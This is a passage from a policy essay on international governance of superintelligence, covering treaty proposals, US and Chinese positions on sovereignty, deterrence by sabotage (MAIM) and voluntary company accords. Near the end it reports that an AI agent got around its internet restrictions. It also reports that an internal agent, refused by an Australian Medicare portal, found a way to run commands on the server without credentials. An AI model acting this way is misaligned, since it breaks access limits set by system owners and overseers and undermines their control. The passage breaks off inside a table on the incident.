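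Whoever classifies a system would therefore decide how much sovereignty states lose. The paper suggests a council to make political decisions, a scientific commission to advise it, and an agency to set standards and monitor compliance. A state worried about its independence should care more about the council's voting rule than about the promise to infringe on sovereignty as little as possible.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the protocol first, but want it to apply to every country eventually. They also want it soon, though past conventions have taken very different lengths of time to produce a protocol. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two years. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in five years, which then took another eight to enter into force.

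### The statement of 21 September 2026

The most prominent recent attempt to start such negotiations is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published on 21 September 2026. Frontier models are the most advanced ones. The president of the European Commission signed the call, as did leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

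The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also call on governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

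A body that sets standards and convenes meetings takes almost no sovereignty from a state, but one that verifies compliance might need inspectors. None of these three functions includes the power to stop a project. Browne and Miotti want a ban, whereas this statement does not even call for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

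Stubb himself would go further and prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because they are smaller and more focused.

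The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Italy and Poland did not sign. Two days later the White House science adviser told the Security Council that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports.

The initiative has continued without them. On 28 October leaders from 31 countries met online, and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

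Other governments have set up parallel efforts. In October the G7's digital ministers agreed to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. On 9 November France launched a separate call in Paris. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists six states and ten companies among the signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clear responsibilities and an early-warning system. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and that Britain wants AI near the top of the G20's agenda in 2027. Three days after the Paris launch, Britain and Norway promised closer dialogue on governing advanced AI in the Cabinet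 Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

The two leading powers were talking separately. In November the US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

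None of these announcements created the institution or set a date for negotiating it. For now, several overlapping bodies are forming, mainly because each new forum is easier to join than a treaty. Having several forums can bring in more participants. France stayed out of the September statement but led the one in November, which the companies that build the models signed. But a government can join three forums without accepting a binding duty in any of them.

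### Could a narrow treaty stay narrow?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which have few uses outside reactors and weapons. AI has no equally distinctive ingredient. A drug company, an army and a superintelligence project may use the same chips and many of the same methods. A treaty meant for superintelligence projects could therefore end up governing the whole AI industry.

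This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The MIRI draft's falling thresholds and limits on research are extensions of this kind, and both serve the original purpose. The CIGI convention would be broad from the start, with nine possible protocol subjects, including military AI, manipulation and the sharing of income from AI.

Even the word "superintelligence" is now ambiguous. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that Trump told the UN America would now use "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence. Under that usage, a treaty on superintelligence might cover every chatbot. Miotti defines it more narrowly, as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. But inspectors cannot test for that before the system exists, so they need something they can measure in advance, such as training compute.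 Any such measure will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

Supporters reply that banning one more technology would hardly change the power of governments. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that states already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a police state, but it is less convincing about sovereignty, because foreign inspectors would hold some of the new power.

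A better reply is that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a general-purpose industry and forbids only one use of it. The convention applies to all toxic chemicals but allows them for peaceful purposes, so a city can still disinfect its water with chlorine. AI is harder to regulate this way because nobody fills a shell with nerve gas by accident, whereas a company could create a superintelligence while trying to build a better office assistant. The rules would have to depend on what a system can do as well as what its makers intend.

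Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects a different kind of expansion. An October 2025 open letter, which Browne signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He concludes that governments would need an approved institution to build it, and he calls this the worst possible way to do so because a group of governments with armies and police would then control the most powerful technology ever made.

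A ban does not have to lead there. If nobody finds a convincing proof of safety, the ban can continue, and researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. Still, Ball's worry is plausible, since the CIGI proposal includes an international laboratory for systems just below the forbidden level.

Governments could limit the expansion by requiring every state's consent to a new subject, as separate protocols do. They could apply the same rule to thresholds, but then one reluctant government could keep a limit unchanged after advances in technology had made it outdated. As a compromise, the treaty could set how far officials may lower a threshold before they must ask governments again. Each state would then at least know, when it signs, the most it could lose.

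### Would a treaty that states accept be too weak?

Every safeguard against expansion makes a treaty easier to sign but may make it less useful. The Indian Express columnist cites the UN's work on cyberattacks as a warning. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. The norms are still voluntary, and attackers continue to hit critical infrastructure with impunity.

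Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the September statement will waste time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather have the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the UN meetings, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the calls for coordination but also asks every country to act at once. The measures he wants include licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself.

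National laws like these could put real pressure on any company that needs European or American customers. They would have little effect on a Chinese military project that sells nothing abroad, so they cannot fully replace an agreement with China.

The Indian Express columnist suggests making a few duties binding from the start and leaving the rest as guidance:

- independent testing before release for models above an agreed computing threshold
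- reports of serious incidents to a shared registry within a fixed period
- advance notice of large training runs
- proof that developers can suspend or withdraw a dangerous system.

None of these duties would stop a country from building superintelligence, but they would make it harder to do so unnoticed. That may be enough if each state is willing to stop as long as the other does, but if one wants to win the race regardless, the other would only get a warning.

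A weaker treaty can also do more good than a strict one if more countries join it. Suppose a strict treaty removes 90% of the risk from its members, but countries responsible for half the world's risk refuse to sign. It then removes 45% of the total. A milder treaty that every country signs, and that halves the risk from each, removes 50%. If the milder treaty removed only a tenth, the strict one would do more good, so the four duties would need to change what developers do as well as what outsiders know. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggests that narrower rules aimed at security risks may be more practical now that broader AI summits have exposed deep divisions.

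Weak treaties sometimes become stronger. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and within three years the parties had agreed to phase them out. It helped a great deal that industry had found substitutes, but the protocol had also restricted trade with countries outside it from the beginning and let members speed up the cuts by vote. The cyber norms had neither provision. A first treaty on superintelligence could require little and still be worth signing, as long as it included a way to tighten the rules and a penalty for staying out. Miotti thinks governments might have only a few years to do this before monitoring becomes impossible.

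## The case for leaving authority with states

No treaty on superintelligence can do much without the United States, and the US government wants every country to make its own rules for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council in September 2026 that the American people's representatives would regulate AI on their behalf. "You should do the same for your people," he added. Someone can agree with him and still think AI is dangerous, because the case for national authority depends mainly on who can correct a mistake.

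### Voters, experiments and delay

If an American regulator closes a laboratory for no good reason, voters can elect a Congress that overrules it. If an international agency does the same, American voters cannot remove its officials. Their president can object in the agency's council, but other governments may outvote him, and some of those governments have never won a free election. A world parliament would not help much, because Americans would elect about 4% of its members if seats followed population.

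This argument is strongest against bodies that can outvote a state or that a state cannot leave without serious harm to itself. Under the MIRI draft, for example, French voters could not dismiss an American or Chinese inspector who stopped a French company from training a model. The argument is much weaker against an agency that only inspects under a treaty, since a newly elected government could leave the treaty.

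National authority also lets countries learn from one another's rules. If any one set of rules has a 20% chance of working well, a single world regulator has a 20% chance of success. If ten countries try different rules, the chance that at least one set works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and other countries can then copy the rules that worked. The real figure would be lower because countries also copy one another's mistakes.

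The case for letting countries experiment is weaker when one country's failure can ruin others that did not choose the risk. Countries can safely try different rules for medical chatbots, but they may not survive to learn from the worst attempt at regulating superintelligence. If each of the ten sets of rules carries a 1% chance of a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

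Central control could also slow a useful technology. At the same Security Council meeting, Amodei described a molecular discovery by his company that might lead to new gene therapies, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A bad global rule would delay such a therapy everywhere instead of in one country, and repealing the rule might take as long as agreeing on it did. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. That should also worry supporters of a global authority, who want it to keep up with a danger that changes every few months.

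### What Kratsios rejects and accepts

Kratsios first set out the American position at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He trusted instead in free citizens, prudent statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, and warned that too much regulation makes tyranny more likely. He accepted diplomacy and agreements between governments, and offered allies American technology to build their own AI systems.

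This was a sharp change in American policy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration backed the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Only the treaty was binding, so Washington had turned against a good deal of voluntary cooperation as well as central control.

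The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that its two new AI bodies were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He was right about those bodies, but the secretary-general, António Guterres, had just told the Security Council that the world needed "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, also describes the UN as considering curbs on AI. Kratsios therefore had some reason to expect the UN to go beyond giving advice, though a proposal that requires states' consent falls far short of central control.

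In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He told countries to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". There are options between these two. A treaty with inspectors, which a state can leave on three months' notice, does more than a symbolic declaration, and by the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* judgment, a state that signs one is exercising its sovereignty. Kratsios did not explain why such a treaty would sacrifice self-determination.

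He was much more willing to cooperate on spreading the technology. He announced a programme to connect foreign companies' products to American systems, industry-led standards for AI agents, and volunteers to help developing countries use AI. He also announced loans and other finance, partly through a new World Bank fund, so he does not object to every international institution.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, named cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes as examples of dangers on which the United States might work with other countries. He said the administration had not yet decided, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). His examples did not include engineered pandemics or loss of control.

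Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September, a day after Trump had used his General Assembly speech to mock warnings about AI. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Trump compared them to predictions of death from global warming. Kratsios sounded less dismissive, saying his government had worked with the leading laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses for fixing security flaws and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses.

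His view of who should act had not changed. In remarks quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he said that rapid progress was no reason for a pause or new global structures. He supported international dialogue but warned, as Yeni Şafak reports, that it must not "drift towards global governance". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted governments to develop their own expertise and focus on sharing best practices.

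The advice to regulate for one's own people is hard to reconcile with American policy towards Europe. Nextgov reports that US officials have warned the European Union against regulating AI further, although its elected parliament approved the existing rules. CSIS adds that the American export programme aims to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. Countries that buy the technology could end up following standards that their own voters never approved. Kratsios answers that buyers will own their systems and can adapt them to local needs. Owning the systems gives buyers more control than renting would, but they would still have no say in how American companies develop the next model.

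### Thierer's argument against a global regulator

Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would pursue "permissionless innovation", which means letting people develop a technology without first getting a regulator's permission. Adam Thierer, who had written a book defending that idea, has also made the fullest policy argument against a global AI regulator. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) asks whether worldwide controls are practical and whether they could create even bigger dangers.

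Thierer complains that people define the risks poorly. He would reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and objects when critics apply it to social media sites. Loose language exaggerates some threats, draws attention and money away from others, and is not precise enough for regulation. Supporters of global rules partly agree. At the UN in 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common ways of measuring capabilities. Governments could work together to define the terms more precisely, and Thierer should not object if the resulting standards are voluntary.

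Thierer also calls bans and pauses futile, citing the record of earlier treaties and arguing that many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He wants the United States to work with other countries against threatening uses of AI while making sure it has whatever capabilities its adversaries have. Matching adversaries is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it could start the race it was meant to guard against, because a rival may take the buildup as evidence that the United States has decided to race.

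Controls can also create dangers. Thierer argues that if developers must prove a system is harmless before releasing it, society may lose inventions that would have saved lives. Worldwide bans could also restrict civil liberties and make countries hostile to one another. In 2023 he could point to an article that proposed air strikes on data centres, and two years later the MIRI draft set out conditions for such strikes. Thierer still accepts stricter rules for some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

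His historical evidence supports his case less well. He cites research which found that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States, but American regulators did that without any global authority. The nuclear example does support the argument from experiments, because France was free to follow its own rules and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors. A world regulator with American rules might have prevented that.

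Instead of a global regulator, Thierer wants what he calls "adhocracy", in which governments, companies and professional bodies devise solutions as problems arise. They would talk constantly to notice new risks early and would rely on soft law. Small groups of states would fill gaps without waiting for the rest of the world. He takes internet governance as a model for spreading responsibility among many centres. Professional bodies would develop ethical norms, and AI developers would help uphold them.

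Such a system can start quickly, and its members can drop a rule that fails. The forums and declarations of autumn 2026 already resemble it. But developers have cast doubt on whether it is enough. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" belong to the community whose norms Thierer relies on, and they still asked the US government for help.

Thierer's system also has no way to compel a state that ignores it. The remaining protection would be deterrence and defence by individual states.

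### China's version

China also wants states to keep their authority, but to make common rules through the UN. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the UN should play the central role and countries should base AI norms and standards on broad consensus. A year later the foreign ministry again called the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

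China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. CSIS describes it as making the UN the main forum for AI rules and tying those rules to closing the digital gap between rich and poor countries. The plan also lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. That month, China also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

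Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative followed in September 2025. It covers all international affairs, and Ma told the Council that it should also guide the governance of AI. Its first principle is sovereign equality, which means that all states, large or small, should take part in decisions as equals and run their domestic affairs without outside interference.

Consensus suits these principles because no state has to accept a rule it opposes. The result would mostly be talks and soft law, at the bottom of the scale. Non-interference allows inspections that a state consents to, and China already admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under non-interference, other countries cannot inspect a state that refuses.

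The equality among states that China advocates does not extend to the Security Council, where China has a veto and whose role in AI governance Ma called indispensable. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in a state's domestic affairs except when the Council takes enforcement measures. China can block any such measure against itself, while a state without a veto, such as Kenya, cannot. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states held too many of its fifteen seats.

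Many developing countries want sovereignty to give them practical control over AI and data. Algeria's foreign minister listed sovereignty first among his concerns and wanted states to have authority over their own data. He said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. An African government may therefore have every legal right to regulate AI but little practical control over it. China promised developing countries 200 training programmes in AI and the digital economy, while Kratsios offered them American systems and the finance to buy them.

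CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence, since rules made by consensus would give the United States less say. That is plausible, but the American export programme is just as self-interested. Neither government's motives show which arrangement would be safer.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Each country's own lawmakers | Each country at home, with common norms agreed through the UN |
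| Can a majority bind a state that objects? | No | No, if the norms need consensus |
| Cooperation on dangers | Sharing best practices, and perhaps joint work on cyberattacks, infrastructure and deepfakes | Cross-border emergency response, and joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI |
| Trade in AI technology | Exports to partners, with controls on advanced chips for China | Free choice of supplier, and no technological barriers |

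Neither China nor the United States proposes giving up final authority over AI within its own borders, and each says it wants other countries to control their own AI. They disagree about the UN's role and about trade. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in 2026 that every state may choose its own AI technology, and he condemned exclusive groups that force countries to take sides, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). China sees American export controls as interference with that choice, while the United States sees deciding what to sell to a rival as an ordinary use of sovereignty.

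The two governments also justify sovereignty differently. Kratsios bases it on voters and the representatives they elect, so his argument gives little support to a state whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. China bases it on the equality of states, which protects a dictatorship as fully as a democracy. An American who accepts Kratsios's argument has a good reason to keep authority over American laboratories in Washington, but no reason to expect Beijing to supervise Chinese laboratories well.

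### No vote over dangers made abroad

The Nonzero piece *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from disasters that start in other countries. Its examples are a pandemic caused by a bioweapon designed abroad with AI, a cyberthreat that copies and adapts itself, and a war between the United States and China over superintelligence. American voters, who can remove a Congress that regulates badly, have no such power over the officials who supervise a laboratory in Hangzhou.

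The same is true of foreigners who face dangers from California. Kratsios himself said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Their governments can regulate how people use a chatbot at home, but they have no authority over the lab that trains the next one. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public should help. If only the American government helps make them, most of the people at risk still have no vote.

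How much a country gains from keeping authority over its own rules depends on where its danger comes from. If half the world's AI risk came from American projects, and strict American rules could remove all of that half, those rules would cut the total by 50%. A treaty that cut the risk from every country by 30% would reduce the total by only 30%. For a country that produces 1% of the risk, even perfect national rules would remove only 1%, while the treaty would still remove 30%. Governments can therefore disagree about global rules even when they agree about the danger. The United States could also combine the two approaches. If its own rules removed its half of the risk and the treaty cut the other half by 30%, the total would fall by 65%.

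Defenders of national authority can answer that a vote in a global body would also give people little control over foreign dangers. Kenyans would elect fewer than 1% of the members of a world parliament, and the majority might approve the Californian project anyway. Kenyans alone would have little control, but most countries, like Kenya, share the danger and have no leading AI laboratory. Their representatives would often vote together and could then outvote those of the few countries that have such laboratories. This prospect gives the United States and China a strong reason to stay out.

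Elected governments can address particular foreign dangers by agreement, without creating a body that can outvote them. At the UN, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's compliance. American voters would choose the government that signed such a treaty and could later elect one that left it. They would gain some protection from foreign laboratories while keeping control of their own lawmakers.

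Allowing states to withdraw from a treaty is a workable answer only if its defenders drop the claim that international efforts are either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. It also makes American promises less reliable, because China would have to consider whether the next president would keep the treaty. A longer notice period would reduce this problem. With a two-year period, for example, the United States could still leave if its voters changed their minds, but it would remain bound by the treaty for another two years.

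## Whether states can contain the danger without giving up authority

A government that doubts its rival will keep a treaty can try to protect itself without other states' agreement. It can threaten to wreck a dangerous project abroad, build defences at home, or regulate the companies under its jurisdiction. In principle, it could do all of this without accepting foreign inspectors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

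The best-known plan of this kind comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that rivals have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it succeeds. They hope that fear of sabotage will keep states from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

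A state might start by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then openly attack a data centre's computers, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. For this to work, a state must detect the rival's project, be able to stop it, and keep the conflict from growing into a war.

Detection is the weakest of these. Hendrycks would treat fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors, as a reason to intervene. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this trigger comes very late. Companies also hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better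 algorithm, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of running a dangerous project in any year. Spies detect 90% of such projects, but they also raise an alarm in 5% of the years when there is no project. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones on average, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong almost three times in four.

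Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. A vague trigger may be enough to frighten a rival, but it doesn't help the government that has to decide whether to attack.

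The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects must also be believable. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. In the war games he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are easier targets, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury and most laboratories have poor security.

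Even reliable sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its project as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose success is worth 100 times the cost of trying. If sabotage works nine times in ten, an attempt still returns ten times its cost on average. Sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time for the average return to fall below the cost. A rival could instead threaten something besides the project, but that makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful in itself, and that a state which carried on through repeated sabotage would reveal its intentions.

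*Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories learn to resist cyberattacks, states that want to sabotage them will have only missiles left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by American security experts, recommends that the United States commit to sanctions and other responses against anyone who attacks its AI infrastructure. This policy would punish the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

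A strike could also come in the middle of another crisis. An AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to end in war, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and the Heritage Foundation found in an exercise that a conventional war there could lead to limited nuclear war. Rehman and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack anyway, but a government that adopts the doctrine will also prepare the attack, and its rival will see the preparations.

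Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a way to reach those forms, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors show that its project is harmless. If so, deterrence postpones the loss of authority more than it avoids it, because the state would admit the inspectors under threat and its rival would judge what they found.

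### The nuclear record

Defenders of deterrence can point out that the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 without a world government. Hendrycks and Khoja partly credit mutual assured destruction for this. People who want a stronger authority cite the near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm.

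Both sides can also cite these incidents. Petrov's good judgement can be read as evidence that the system had a working safeguard or that avoiding war depended on one man. Suppose there were ten such crises. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was 90%. At 5% each it was 60%, and at 20% it was 11%. The record is therefore some evidence against 20%, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 5%. Historians also disagree about how many crises to count.

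States relied on test bans, export controls and nuclear safeguards as well as deterrence, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the peace. We also cannot compare this record with one under an international authority, because no such authority has ever controlled nuclear weapons.

The lesson for AI is weaker still, because nuclear peace rested on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the gain if it does, *D* the harm if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attack pays only if

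*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy is justified only if the gain exceeds 910, about nine times the harm of a nuclear war. If the chance is 90%, a gain of just over 12 is enough. Missile submarines kept this chance, π, low, so each superpower could safely wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe because a rival that wins with a system under its control is too powerful to retaliate against, and a rival that loses control of its system ruins both states.

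Mazarr similarly objects that the Cold War was stable because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is closer but less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Defence

Mazarr would rather make attacks less useful. He wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, stay roughly level with each other, and above all become less vulnerable to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single breakthrough gives one country control over the rest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience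 over winning the AI race or slowing it.

These plans conflict with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr's plan would disperse, conceal and fortify them, which would also make a later treaty harder to verify because inspectors cannot monitor hidden data centres.

Protective technology has a wider appeal because a country can filter the air in its schools without other countries' consent, and the filters work against pathogens released by terrorists or by states that never sign treaties. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND exercise about AI-assisted biological weapons in which the proposed defences included biological surveillance and early warning.

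How effective a defence must be depends on the attack. If each person with a virus would infect three others, masks, filters and vaccines must block more than two thirds of infections for the outbreak to shrink. If each would infect ten, they must block more than nine tenths. In both cases, the defence can contain the outbreak even if it often fails to prevent individual infections.

Computer networks are harder to defend. Suppose a country has 1,000 critical systems, the failure of any one would be a disaster, and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding a determined attack. The chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Defenders must repair every old system in the country because an attacker needs only one way in, so attacking may stay easier than defending for a long time. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI generally favours the attacker, although defenders could use the same AI to find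 the flaws first.

Countries also neglect defences they could maintain on their own. CSIS's *Red Kraken* criticises the short-term extensions that keep the American law on sharing information about cyberattacks in force. No foreign government or treaty prevents the United States from fixing this.

### Promises and national laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company developing frontier models promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee all of this. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

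The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become. At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That gives a company little encouragement to stop when its auditor is worried. The text allows that the promises might later become law. If Congress made them law, outside audits could help considerably in catching careless work in American laboratories.

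The companies have sometimes paused voluntarily. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. These pauses were expensive, and they show that companies can stop despite competition. But the companies controlled when the pauses began and ended. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

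National laws are harder to drop, and they can apply to companies abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But it gives the EU much less power over a model that a company is still testing in California.

### The Australian portal

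In June 2026 a model of that kind broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to OpenAI's notice to the government, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

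The slow response to an OpenAI agent's hack of a Medicare web portal was more alarming than the hack's impact. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the non-public material the agent accessed included aggregate statistics and file names, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

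| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal |
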